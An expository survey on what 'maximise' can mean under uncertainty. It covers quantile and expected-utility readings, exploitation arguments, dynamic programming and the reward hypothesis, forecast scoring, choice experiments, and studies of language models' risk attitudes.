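A chooser with foresight would refuse the first trade but might still accept a different one. Suppose they can choose between the sure 10 dollars and the gamble after the first draw, and the trader offers to remove the gamble for a dollar. They expect to gamble otherwise, so paying raises their median outcome from 0 to 9 dollars. However, it leaves them a dollar worse off than taking the sure 10 dollars without paying. A chooser who could commit to the sure amount would not pay.

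de Castro and Galvao infer from the consistency of recursive quantile preferences that nobody can use such a "money pump" against them. Their model, however, takes the times at which news arrives as fixed. Suppose a ticket pays 20 dollars if two draws both succeed, with chances of 60% and 55%, and the holder will hear both results together. Its recursive median is 0. If the holder can pay 5 dollars to hear the first result early, the recursive median rises to 15, so they pay. There is no decision left for the early news to improve, so the fee is a certain loss. A recursive quantile maximiser is therefore safe only from traders who cannot change the timetable.

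In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects all three premises of the exploitation argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems at least roughly as cognitively capable as humans. The first premise is that anyone who violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is open to trades that guarantee a loss. The second is that capable systems will avoid such losses. Together these imply that capable systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this will help us to predict what they do.

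The first premise fails for continuity. Philosophers have constructed trades that guarantee a loss to people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but nobody has done so for continuity. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. That looks extravagant, but the penny still removes a risk, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. This matters for the guaranteed minimum because continuity is the axiom it violates most drastically.

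Bales disputes the second premise, arguing that full immunity to exploitation would probably take more resources than it is worth. A weakness does harm only if someone exploits it, which requires knowing the chooser's preferences and controlling the goods involved. Fraud, threats and superior knowledge work just as well against expected-utility maximisers. Full consistency also takes computation and development effort that could go elsewhere. Competition has not eliminated the many company boards that decide by majority vote, even though a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales concludes that exploitation may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility without making them do so fully.

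Bales disputes the third premise, arguing that *any* behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we describe the outcomes finely enough. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. They may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. We could defend the median maximiser's trades in the same way if we counted 10 dollars before the draw and 10 dollars after it as different goods. But this defence doesn't work for someone who cares only about the final number of dollars or lives, who really does lose by making the trades.

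Even then, the argument doesn't favour maximising the expected number of lives, because the cautious coordinator who maximises the expected square root would also refuse the trader's offers. So exploitation may be a reason not to maximise the median, but it gives a coordinator no reason to choose C over A.

### Working backwards from the last decision

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The total reward is called the *return*.

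*Dynamic programming* solves such a problem by starting at the end. Let V_h(s) be the highest expected reward still obtainable from state s at step h. Once we know the values for the next step, we can compute those for the current one:

V_h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation*. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step, which is more than 10⁶⁰, but dynamic programming uses the equation to find the best one with only 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 evaluations.

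For the rescue mission, the highest expectation on arrival is 11, so the value before departure is 0.6 × 11 = 6.6. If we use medians instead, the procedure selects the gamble on arrival, because its median of 20 is more than 10. This produces a plan with a median of 0, even though a plan with a median of 10 was available.

### The readings that dynamic programming can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which readings the backward procedure can optimise exactly. So that no reading fails for lack of stored information, they consider an idealised version of the procedure that stores the whole distribution of the reward still to come, not just one number. At each state, it picks the action whose distribution the reading ranks highest. A reading passes if this produces the best policy in every Markov decision process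 with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

Marthe and colleagues show that a reading must satisfy two conditions to pass. The first is essentially the independence axiom. The procedure selects an action in one state without using information about the states the process might have reached instead, so those other states must not affect the ranking. The second, *translation*, is that adding the same amount to two options must not reverse their order. This is necessary because the procedure leaves out the reward already collected.

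The median satisfies translation, since saving ten more people for certain raises every median by ten, but it violates independence. The expected square root satisfies independence but violates translation. A coordinator who maximises it prefers A to C when nobody else is safe, and C to A when 10,000 others are.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any continuous reading that satisfies independence ranks options in the same way as some expected utility. The translation condition then rules out all utility functions except straight lines and exponentials. So the only continuous readings that pass are the *generalized means*, or readings that rank options in the same way:

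U_λ(X) = (1/λ) log E(e^(λX))

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expectation. A negative λ gives more weight to bad results, and a positive λ gives more weight to good ones. For the original four rescue options, C scores about 65 at λ = −0.001, which beats A's 40, but only 10.5 at λ = −0.01. A overtakes C when λ falls below about −0.0024. Neither B nor D is best for any λ.

Generalized means pass because a fixed amount separates cleanly from an uncertain one:

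U_λ(c + X) = c + U_λ(X)

The chooser can therefore forget past rewards without affecting the choice, but this also means that their caution can never depend on how much they already have. The utility that made a hundred of Samuelson's coin tosses a hundred times as bad as one corresponds to a generalized mean with λ ≈ −0.007. It had this effect because the generalized means of independent gambles add up.

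"Continuous" here means that a small change in an option's distribution, measured by the area between the old and new cumulative curves, makes only a small change in its score. Expected shortfall is continuous, so the theorem excludes it. Quantiles and the guaranteed minimum can jump when the curve moves slightly, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The backward procedure still fails for quantiles because they violate independence. It works for the guaranteed minimum because the minimum of several minimums is the overall minimum. The guaranteed minimum is also the limit of U_λ as λ falls towards minus infinity.

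If rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at each step, the generalized means with λ other than 0 also fail. Dynamic programming can still maximise them, but only with a different λ at each step, so the best action in a given state may depend on the time.

### Keeping a tally, or approximating

The theorem limits one method, and other readings can still be optimised with more computation. Marthe and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott with one remedy, which is to include the reward collected so far in the state. The coordinator with the square-root utility can then use the Bellman equation, because "ten rescues left and 400 people saved" and "ten rescues left and 10,000 people saved" are different states. A coordinator with a fixed target can use it too, and so can a median maximiser, by trying one target after another. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* instead tracks how much of the original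 allowance for falling short remains. Both approaches increase the number of states, and Marthe and colleagues describe the first as needing much more computation in practice.

Approximation is the other possibility. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, a program estimates the distribution of the return and not only its mean. The exact distribution may have far too many possible amounts to store, so the program might replace it at each step with N equally likely amounts, taken from evenly spaced quantiles. Errors build up as the steps accumulate. For H steps, with rewards that vary within a range of width Δ, Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in evaluating a fixed policy is at most

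L × H² × Δ/(2N)

where L measures how sensitive the reading is. For expected shortfall over the worst share α, L is 1/α, so more cautious measures are harder to estimate.

They tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each with an even chance of a reward of 0 or 1, using N = 1,000. For the worst tenth of results, the bound allows an error of up to 24.5 on a total that can only range from 0 to 70. The actual errors grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts, but were smaller than the bound by a roughly constant factor.

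No bound of this form is possible for a single quantile. If an option saves nobody or 100 people with almost equal chances, a tiny error in the probabilities can move the median from 0 to 100. The bound also applies only to evaluating a policy someone has already chosen. It doesn't guarantee that a program working backwards with the approximate distributions will find the best policy.

### When can a reward express a goal?

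In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. The standard objective is the expected return, but the definition of a Markov decision process does not require this. A program could use the same states, actions and rewards to maximise the median return. Using the expectation makes the Bellman equation work. It also makes learning simple, because a program can estimate an expectation by moving its current estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new result. If it instead moved the estimate up or down by the same small amount each time, depending only on whether the result was higher or lower, the estimate would settle near the median.

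Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* gives the convention a more ambitious justification. The hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is true, an expectation maximiser could pursue any goal, and choosing a reading would amount to choosing the right reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Together the five axioms guarantee a utility function with

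u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom says that an earlier step may shrink later differences, but must shrink them all in the same proportion. If γ is always 1, it doesn't change them at all.

Maximising the median violates the independence axiom. Maximising the expected square root of the number of people saved satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. If nobody has been saved yet, saving 1,000 people adds √1,000 ≈ 31.6 to utility, and saving 40 adds about 6.3. If the first step has already saved 10,000 people, saving another 1,000 adds only about 4.9, and saving another 40 adds about 0.2. The gain from saving 1,000 has shrunk to 15% of its original size and the gain from saving 40 to 3%, so no single multiplier γ fits both.

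An exponential utility does pass. If u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), where a is positive and x is the number of people saved, then

u(x + y) = (1 − e^(−ax)) + e^(−ax)u(y)

This has the required form, with a reward of 1 − e^(−ax) and a discount of e^(−ax). The more people a step saves, the less weight the later steps get. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that some rational preferences require a multiplier as well as an additive reward.

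However, most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount, which makes even exponential caution impossible to express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order by return, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, then one return must be a straight-line function of the other. So a designer can't construct a second reward whose return is the square root, the logarithm or an exponential of the first reward's return.

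Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns a return of 5 and one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the higher expectation, 5.5, but someone might still prefer the first. The theorem shows that no change to the reward can make a standard program choose accordingly in general, though it is possible in particular environments. If the whole reward comes at the end, for instance, the designer can apply any curve to it. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new reward may lead to different behaviour in another one.

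How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If the aim is a single known policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives a trivial solution, which is to reward each action that follows the policy with +1 and every other action with −1. This would also work for the policy with the best median, but someone would have to find that policy first. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, because in complex problems training rarely finds the best one. Their standard is more useful to a designer who doesn't already know the best policy.

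Bowling and colleagues describe a case where the better policy requires remembering an earlier reward. A program first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Suppose its objective is the mean return minus k times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1. The second policy is better if k is above 2, but a program can't follow it if its state doesn't record the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

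*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals, because the hypothesis also excludes goals that can't be compared or have no common scale. Skalse and Abate note that special-purpose algorithms can already learn many tasks that no standard reward expresses. So these limits are a reason to change the objective, and do not show that machines can learn only to maximise expectations.

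### Training for a tail or for the best attempt

Suppose a program can learn one of two methods. The careful method always scores 7. The bold method scores 9 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

| Training objective | Careful method | Bold method |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 7 | **8.55** |
| Median score | 7 | **9** |
| Expected shortfall over the worst tenth | **7** | 4.5 |

Training on the tail average would favour the careful method, but a program that learns only from the worst tenth of its attempts needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same number of useful ones.

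A theorem by Marthe and colleagues implies that backward updates cannot guarantee the best policy for expected shortfall or other averages that give more weight to some quantiles. They report that researchers have nevertheless trained neural networks on these objectives. In some experiments, the networks learned faster and reached a higher *expected* return than with the usual objective. Marthe and colleagues suggest that the change of objective alters how a program explores. If so, the experiments are evidence that a different reading can help in training, but only weak evidence about which reading the finished program should follow.

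Developers of language models can also aim for the best of several attempts. This suits mathematics and programming, where a checker can often tell whether an answer is right. For k independent attempts with results X₁ to Xₖ, the objective is

E(max(X₁, …, Xₖ))

The expected result of the best of k attempts, like expected shortfall, belongs to the rank-dependent family. Its risk function is r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds if each succeeds with probability p. The expected result of the worst of k attempts has the risk function r(p) = p^k. When k = 2, this is p², the risk function of the cautious donor and coordinator in Buchak's theory.

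The number of attempts allowed per problem could change what a model learns. Suppose it can answer problems in one of two styles. With the first, it always solves the same 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. With the second, it varies its approach and has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first style solves twice as many. With two it is still ahead, by 40% to 36%, but with three the second style leads by 49% to 40%, and with ten by 89% to 40%. Training for the best of ten attempts would therefore favour the second style. If users then gave the model only one attempt, or could not tell which of its ten answers was right, they would get a correct answer half as often as with the first style.

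## What do people and machines do when the reading is not stated?

A developer who trains a model for the best of ten attempts has to write that objective into the code, but people often work from instructions that don't say which reading is meant. A common example is a request for a single-number forecast. An economist may be asked to predict next year's growth, or a coastguard officer to predict how many people will need rescuing over a holiday weekend, without being told whether to give the mean, the median or something else.

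### What counts as the best forecast

Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for a point forecast is incomplete unless the person asking either names the feature they want, such as the mean or the 0.75-quantile, or announces the *scoring function*. This is the formula that turns the forecast and the actual result into a penalty.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 0.4 probability that nobody will need rescue, and a 0.2 probability each that 10, 20 or 120 people will (120 if a ferry runs aground). The table shows the average penalty for four forecasts under different scoring functions, with the lowest penalty in each column in bold.

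| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error, with shortfalls counted three times | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,980 | 30 | 90 | **0.6** |
| 10 | 2,480 | **28** | 76 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2,180 | 30 | **70** | 0.8 |
| 30 | **2,080** | 36 | 72 | 1 |

With squared error, the average penalty for a forecast x is the variance plus the squared distance between x and the mean, here 2,080 + (x − 30)². The penalty is lowest when x equals the mean, 30.

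With absolute error, raising the forecast by one person brings it one closer to every higher result and takes it one further from every other result. This lowers the expected error as long as a higher result is more likely than not, so the officer should stop at 10, the median.

The third column uses a *tilted* absolute error, the unequal penalty Manski used to interpret τ. At τ = 0.75, a forecast that is one person too low is penalised three times as heavily as one that is one person too high. Raising the forecast lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher result is above one quarter, so the best forecast is 20, the 0.75-quantile. An officer who wanted only the best chance of being exactly right would forecast 0, the most likely result, or *mode*.

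All of this assumes that the officer minimises the *average* penalty. An officer who minimised the median absolute error would forecast 5, which is off by exactly 5 with probability 0.6. So even a published scoring function determines the forecast only if the forecaster knows which summary of the penalty to minimise, such as its average or its median.

Gneiting uses a simulation to show what goes wrong when the scoring function and the forecasts don't match. Three forecasters predict the price of a volatile asset on 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the price arises and always forecasts its true mean for the day. The optimist always says 5, about five times the long-run average, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest relative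 error, which divides each error by the forecast. The statistician could have lowered the absolute error to 0.86 by forecasting the median, which is less than half the mean here.

Businesses often score forecasts by absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual result. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it. This measure rewards forecasts that are far too low. Suppose a firm will sell 100 units with probability 0.9 and 10 units otherwise. Forecasting 100 gives an average error of 90%, because the forecast is out by 900% one time in ten. Forecasting 10 gives an average error of 81%, so the forecaster scores better by predicting a result that has only a 10% chance.

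Some readings have no scoring function, as Gneiting proves for expected shortfall. If one forecast has the lowest average penalty under two different distributions, it must also have the lowest under any mixture of them, because the penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the other two. But mixing two distributions with the same expected shortfall can produce a different one. Saving ten people for certain has an expected shortfall of 10 over the worst half of results, and so does saving 20 people with probability 0.75 and otherwise nobody. A coin toss between these two options has an expected shortfall of 7.5. A manager therefore can't get honest single-number forecasts of expected shortfall by announcing a penalty.

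### What professional forecasters report

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists give point predictions of growth and inflation, and the probabilities they assign to different ranges. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used these probabilities to interpret the point predictions. Most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The others tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than that distribution's mean, median or mode.

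A prediction near the centre of a forecaster's distribution does little to show which reading the forecaster used. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to growth between 1% and 2%, 0.5 to growth between 2% and 3%, and 0.3 to growth between 3% and 4%. These probabilities imply a mean between 2.1% and 3.1% and a median between 2% and 3%. A prediction of 2.7% could be the mean, the median or the mode.

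The favourable predictions are more informative. A prediction of 3.3% from the same forecaster is above all three central values and would fit an upper quantile, such as the 0.8-quantile. It would also fit a mean rounded up to sound confident, or a forecaster who has revised the prediction but not the probabilities, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the probabilities alone.

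Another approach is to ask forecasters directly, as the European Central Bank did in 2023 with a special survey of its panel's methods. According to the ECB, most members said that their point forecasts referred to the mean of their reported distributions, while others named the median or the mode. The panel's average forecast therefore mixes means, medians and modes.

### An experiment with 242 choices

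Forecasters report a number, but most people reveal their reading, if they have one, only through their choices. de Castro and colleagues ran an experiment to find out how many people choose like quantile maximisers. In the version published in 2022, the quantile model describes 32% to 55% of participants better than expected utility does, depending on the measure. The 2020 draft gave a range of 30% to 50%, and the more detailed figures below also come from that draft.

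In the first part, 61 students at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid 6 dollars with probability p and otherwise 10 dollars. Lottery B paid 2 dollars with probability q and otherwise 16 dollars in half of the choices and 24 dollars in the other half. Both p and q ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in every combination. At the end, each student was paid for one decision, which the computer drew at random from the whole session.

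The design works because the two models' predictions depend on different quantities. B's lower prize is worse than anything A pays, and its higher prize is better. A median maximiser therefore takes B whenever q, the chance of getting only 2 dollars, is below one half, regardless of p and of whether the top prize is 16 or 24 dollars. An expectation maximiser's choice depends on p and the top prize as well as q. If p is 0.5, A is worth 8 dollars on average, and B is worth more than that for q up to 0.57 with the smaller top prize and up to 0.73 with the larger one.

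de Castro and colleagues fitted both models to each student's choices. Each model had one adjustable number. For expected utility it was the exponent γ in u(x) = x^γ, where a γ below 1 means caution, and for the quantile model it was τ. The average γ was 0.87 and the average τ was 0.42, with about 80% of students between 0.3 and 0.6. So on either model most students were somewhat cautious. The quantile model predicted more of the choices correctly for 19 to 25 of the 61 students, and expected utility for 35 to 40, depending on how the researchers turned probabilities into predictions.

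On average, expected utility predicted less than one percentage point more of a student's choices than the quantile model did, or about two more choices out of 242. Many students who count as quantile maximisers would probably have changed category if they had answered a few questions differently. Students of business or economics were less likely to fit the quantile model, which might reflect what their courses teach, though the sample is small.

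The change in the top prize gives better evidence. When the prize rose from 16 to 24 dollars, the average estimated τ hardly moved, staying at 0.38 for women and going from 0.44 to 0.46 for men. But γ fell from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. A person with one fixed power function should have the same exponent in both halves. Someone who ignored the size of the top prize would show the observed pattern, because not responding to a better prize looks like stronger caution if we assume expected utility.

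The students took B somewhat more often when it could pay 24 dollars, so not everyone ignored the top prize. A differently shaped utility function, which values 16 and 24 dollars almost equally, might also fit both halves without any change of reading. De Castro and colleagues accept that few people would keep to the same quantile if the top prize were a million dollars. The students may have followed something like a median rule because the sums were small and the rule was easy.

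### Choosing a rule for a bot

In the second part, each student picked one of six rules, and a bot used it to make 121 choices for them. They did this eight times, with different prizes. Three rules maximised the average of earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. This method reveals what people intend without a statistical model of their mistakes.

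The most popular rules were average earnings and the median. Quantile rules received 38% to 56% of the choices in each round. By the loosest criterion, choosing rules from the same family at least five times out of eight, 19 students were quantile maximisers, 29 were expected-utility maximisers and 13 were neither.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because half of the rules on the menu were quantile rules. If all 61 students had picked at random, we would expect about 22 in each family and 17 in neither. Under the strictest criterion, at least seven choices out of eight, random picking would put only about two students in each family. Ten students met this criterion as quantile maximisers and 12 as expected-utility maximisers, so both groups seem to be real. But the other 39 students, almost two thirds, moved between the families, so many people may have no fixed reading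 of "maximise".

### Dividing money between two assets

de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on portfolio selection*, gave 71 people a different kind of task. In each of 90 rounds, they divided an investment between two assets. Most of the assets paid an amount drawn evenly from a range, such as 0 to 20 dollars, and some paid a fixed sum. The researchers compared the quantile model with *mean–variance* utility, which scores a portfolio S at

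E(S) − (γ/2) Var(S)

where γ now measures dislike of variance. The answer depended on how they grouped the results. When they assessed the models person by person, mean–variance did better overall, but when they assessed them task by task, the quantile model usually did.

The two results can both be right. Suppose that, for every person, the quantile model's predictions are closer by 5 percentage points in 60 of the tasks and further off by 20 points in the other 30. The quantile model then wins two thirds of the tasks, but its average error is over 3 points higher for each person, so mean–variance wins for every person. Counting tasks ignores the size of these differences, so a model that is often slightly better can win most tasks even if occasional large errors give it a higher average error.

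Each model fails on some of the individual tasks. When people chose between a certain 2 dollars and an asset paying 0 to 20, most put less than a quarter of their money in the safe asset, which is close to the quantile maximiser's all-or-nothing choice. But as the safe payment rose, they moved money into it gradually, while a quantile maximiser would switch everything at once. When one asset paid 0 to 20 dollars and the other 0 to 2, people put nearly everything in the better one. They spread their money more when the worse asset paid 0 to 16, even though the better one still dominated it.

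de Castro and colleagues conclude that people behave like quantile maximisers when the difference between the assets is clear, and diversify when it is hard to judge. The clear cases are weak evidence for the quantile model in particular. Mean–variance utility can violate dominance: with γ = 1, it scores the asset paying 0 to 20 dollars at −6.7 and the one paying 0 to 2 at 0.8. A rival that makes this mistake is easy to beat. Someone who simply maximised expected earnings would also have put everything in the better asset.

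### What a choice reveals about the chooser

All these experiments share an *identification* problem, which means that several explanations predict the same observations. Suppose the coordinator chooses A, which saves 40 people for certain, over C, which has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000. The coordinator could be maximising the guaranteed minimum, the median, or the mean of a concave utility, and observing the same choice repeatedly wouldn't tell us which.

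All five coordinators in the table choose A over C, but the five further questions distinguish them, because no two coordinators give the same set of answers. "Gamble" means taking the stated chance of saving the larger number, with nobody saved otherwise. In the fourth question, a storm has a 40% chance of stopping either rescue.

| What the coordinator maximises | A, or a 0.1 chance of 1,000,000 | A, or a 0.999 chance of 1,000 | A or B | A or B, with the storm | D, or 34 people for certain |
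|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | A | A | A | Tie | 34 |
| Median | A | Gamble | B | A | D |
| Mean of √x | Gamble | Gamble | A | A | D |
| Mean of x/(x + 40) | A | Gamble | A | A | D |
| Mean weighted by r(p) = p² | Gamble | Gamble | A | A | 34 |

The first question changes only C's top prize, like the change from 16 to 24 dollars in the lottery experiment. A coordinator who now gambles can't be maximising the minimum or the median. One who still takes A might be maximising either, or might have a utility with an upper limit, like x/(x + 40), which never exceeds 1. The second question distinguishes the guaranteed minimum from the other four readings, since a coordinator using any of those would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk for such a large gain.

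The last question separates the square root from the risk function p². The two give the same result whenever each option has only one possible amount above zero, but D has two. With the square root, D is as good as saving 36 people for certain, and with p² it is as good as saving 32.4.

The table compares five rules, but other rules could give the same answers as one of them. For instance, a coordinator with a fixed target of 50 lives would also take B over A in the third question, and would stay with B in the storm. Switching to A in the storm violates independence, so it rules out expected utility.

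Even then, the coordinator might not be a median maximiser, because a smooth risk function that rises steeply around one half could produce the same switch. Offering a choice between A and a 51% chance of saving 41 people would help to distinguish the two explanations. If utility is linear, only someone who gives a 51% chance a weight of more than 0.975 would choose it over A.

People also make mistakes, so one switch might be a slip. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the questions and decide how much inconsistency to attribute to error. In the draft of the lottery experiment, changing the assumed amount of error moved the average γ from 0.73 to 0.97, while the average τ stayed between 0.41 and 0.43.

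### How language models choose between gambles

Researchers have recently begun to put similar questions to language models. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to generate many such questions. In each one, the model chooses between two options, each with a list of amounts and probabilities. The questions don't label either option as the risky one, because riskiness is relative. Options with several possible amounts could in principle distinguish a curved utility from a change of reading, as D does in the table. The study also reports that a model's attitude to risk can be steered, so a measured attitude need not be permanent.

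Measuring a risk attitude doesn't by itself show which reading is being used either. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) relates how much risk a model perceives in a situation to how cautiously it then acts. In all three tasks, every model became more cautious as the perceived risk rose, but the models differed in how cautious they were overall and in how sharply they reacted. A lower τ and a more sharply curved utility could each make a model more cautious overall.

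*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that an agent might choose a modest sure payment over a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for a larger amount. The study did not try to separate these two reasons. In many cases, though, the models seemed to treat the amount of a good as its utility, and the study argues that a model that maximises the expected amount is probably risk-neutral.

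The argument assumes that larger amounts do not bring increasing returns. Suppose a model's utility is the *square* of the amount and its risk function is p². A gamble with a single prize x, won with probability p, is then worth p²x², which is the square of its expectation, so the model ranks such gambles by their expectation although it is averse to risk. The study's prizes include money and GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Increasing returns are unlikely for money but easier to imagine for GPUs, because ten of them may be useless for a job that needs a hundred.

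The benchmark also concentrates on intermediate probabilities, and its paper recommends further work on very small chances of extreme gains or losses, where the readings differ most. A model that looks like an expectation maximiser at probabilities between 20% and 80% might still treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero, and so refuse to pay Pascal's mugger.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does try to separate a curved utility from a change of reading. It offers models a sure amount or a lottery, and fits a curve for each. The utility of an amount x is x^ρ. The weight of a probability p follows a formula that the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed:

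w(p) = exp(−β(−log p)^α)

With α = β = ρ = 1, this is the ordinary expectation. The weight w(p) plays the same role as the risk function r(p), so the formula covers a range of readings and can approximate the quantiles. With α = 20 and β chosen to put the step at one half, a 40% chance gets almost no weight and a 60% chance gets a weight of 0.998. A median maximiser would therefore have a weighting curve that is nearly vertical at one half.

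Models were also steered towards emotions such as fear. One method of inducing fear made the probability weighting so convex that even a high probability of winning received little weight. This appears to shift the reading of "maximise" towards the guaranteed minimum.

Whether the fit can really tell the two apart depends on the lotteries. If a lottery pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, a model prefers it to a sure amount s when

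w(p) x^ρ > s^ρ, or equivalently w(p)^(1/ρ) x > s

With Prelec's formula, w(p)^(1/ρ) depends on β and ρ only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves every preference unchanged. A model that looks frightened because β is high might equally have a low ρ. *Sparks of Rationality* can still estimate the two separately because it also assumes a formula for how often a model picks the option it ranks lower. But those estimates then depend on that assumption, and lotteries with two or more prizes would give firmer evidence.

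### Goals and the way an agent pursues them

The problem is harder if we don't know what the chooser wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied the general case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a *planner* p, which turns a goal into behaviour. The behaviour is the policy π = p(R). An observer sees only π and wants to work out R.

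Many different pairs produce the same policy. If a coordinator always takes A, any of these would explain it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the guaranteed minimum | Lives saved |
| Maximises the expectation | Square root of lives saved |
| Maximises the expectation | 1 for taking A, 0 for anything else |
| Minimises the expectation | −1 for taking A, 0 for anything else |
| Takes A whatever the reward is | Anything |

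Because of planners like the last one, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation couldn't infer its reward function from that alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. A computer program that contains the simplest pair that produces the behaviour can calculate that behaviour, and needs only a few more lines to define a reward that gives 1 for it and 0 for everything else. The third kind of explanation in the table is therefore never much more complicated than the simplest one. The same holds for the fourth and fifth, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably rule out any of the three. They conclude that an observer needs further assumptions, for example about which actions are mistakes.

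The experiments with gambles assume that people want more money and pursue it in one of a few ways. Without these assumptions, the five questions about the coordinator could not distinguish between the readings. The assumptions are reasonable for students choosing between 6 and 16 dollars, but less safe for a language model, whose answers about money or GPUs may come from imitating how people answer such questions rather than from wanting either.

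Asking people which rule they want, as de Castro and colleagues did with the bot, provides a different kind of evidence. But it too assumes that people understand the rules they are offered and would stand by the results.

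## What must an objective state, and who should choose?

Since observers can't reliably work out an agent's objective from its behaviour, whoever gives the instruction has to state it. An objective determines an action only if it fixes five things:

- the quantity, and the scale on which to count it
- the reading, and its level τ if the reading is a quantile
- whose probabilities to use
- the scope, meaning which choices count together and from what moment (a median maximiser can rank the same two plans differently before departure and on arrival)
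- what to do if options tie

"Save as many lives as possible" fixes only the quantity, and that only loosely. Here are four complete versions for the rescue coordinator:

1. Maximise the mean number of people alive a week after this rescue, counted one by one, using the coastguard's probabilities. If options tie, take the one with the higher guaranteed minimum.
2. Maximise the median of that number, for this rescue, using the same probabilities. If options tie, take the one with the higher mean.
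3. Maximise the 0.25-quantile of that number, for this rescue, using the same probabilities. If options tie, take the one with the higher mean.
4. Maximise the guaranteed minimum of that number, for this rescue, counting as possible any result to which the coastguard gives a probability above zero. If options tie, take the one with the higher 0.01-quantile.

The four readings of "maximise" select C, B, D and A respectively, so an objective that doesn't state the reading leaves all four options open. Leaving out any other item can also change the choice.

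| Version | Choice | Item left out | One way to fill the gap | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | C | Scale | Average the square root of the number | A |
| Median | B | Scope | Total over seven rescues, with the same option each time | C |
| 0.25-quantile | D | Probabilities | The crew's estimate, which gives D a 0.7 chance of saving 45 | A |
| Guaranteed minimum | A | Tie-breaker | Take the higher mean | C |

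The last row assumes that every option carries an extra one-in-a-million risk of saving nobody, so all four minimums are 0 and the choice depends entirely on the tie-breaker. The quantile level also matters, because maximising "a low quantile" selects D at τ = 0.25 but A at τ = 0.1.

Not every reading of "maximise" requires the objective to state every item. The mean always needs a scale but often needs no scope. A quantile needs no scale for a single choice, but a coordinator who wants the quantile of a total needs a unit in which to add up the results. The guaranteed minimum needs the least. Like a quantile, it needs no scale for a single choice, and the scope makes no difference when rescues are independent, because the lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest amounts.

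### Thoma's moral proxy problem

The coordinator acts for other people, who may disagree about how much risk to take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose attitude to risk should count when the decision-maker is a machine. A self-driving car can't bear moral responsibility, so it acts as a proxy for people. Those people might be its users, who each face one choice at a time, or its designers and regulators, who settle thousands of similar choices at once. Thoma calls deciding between them the *moral proxy problem*.

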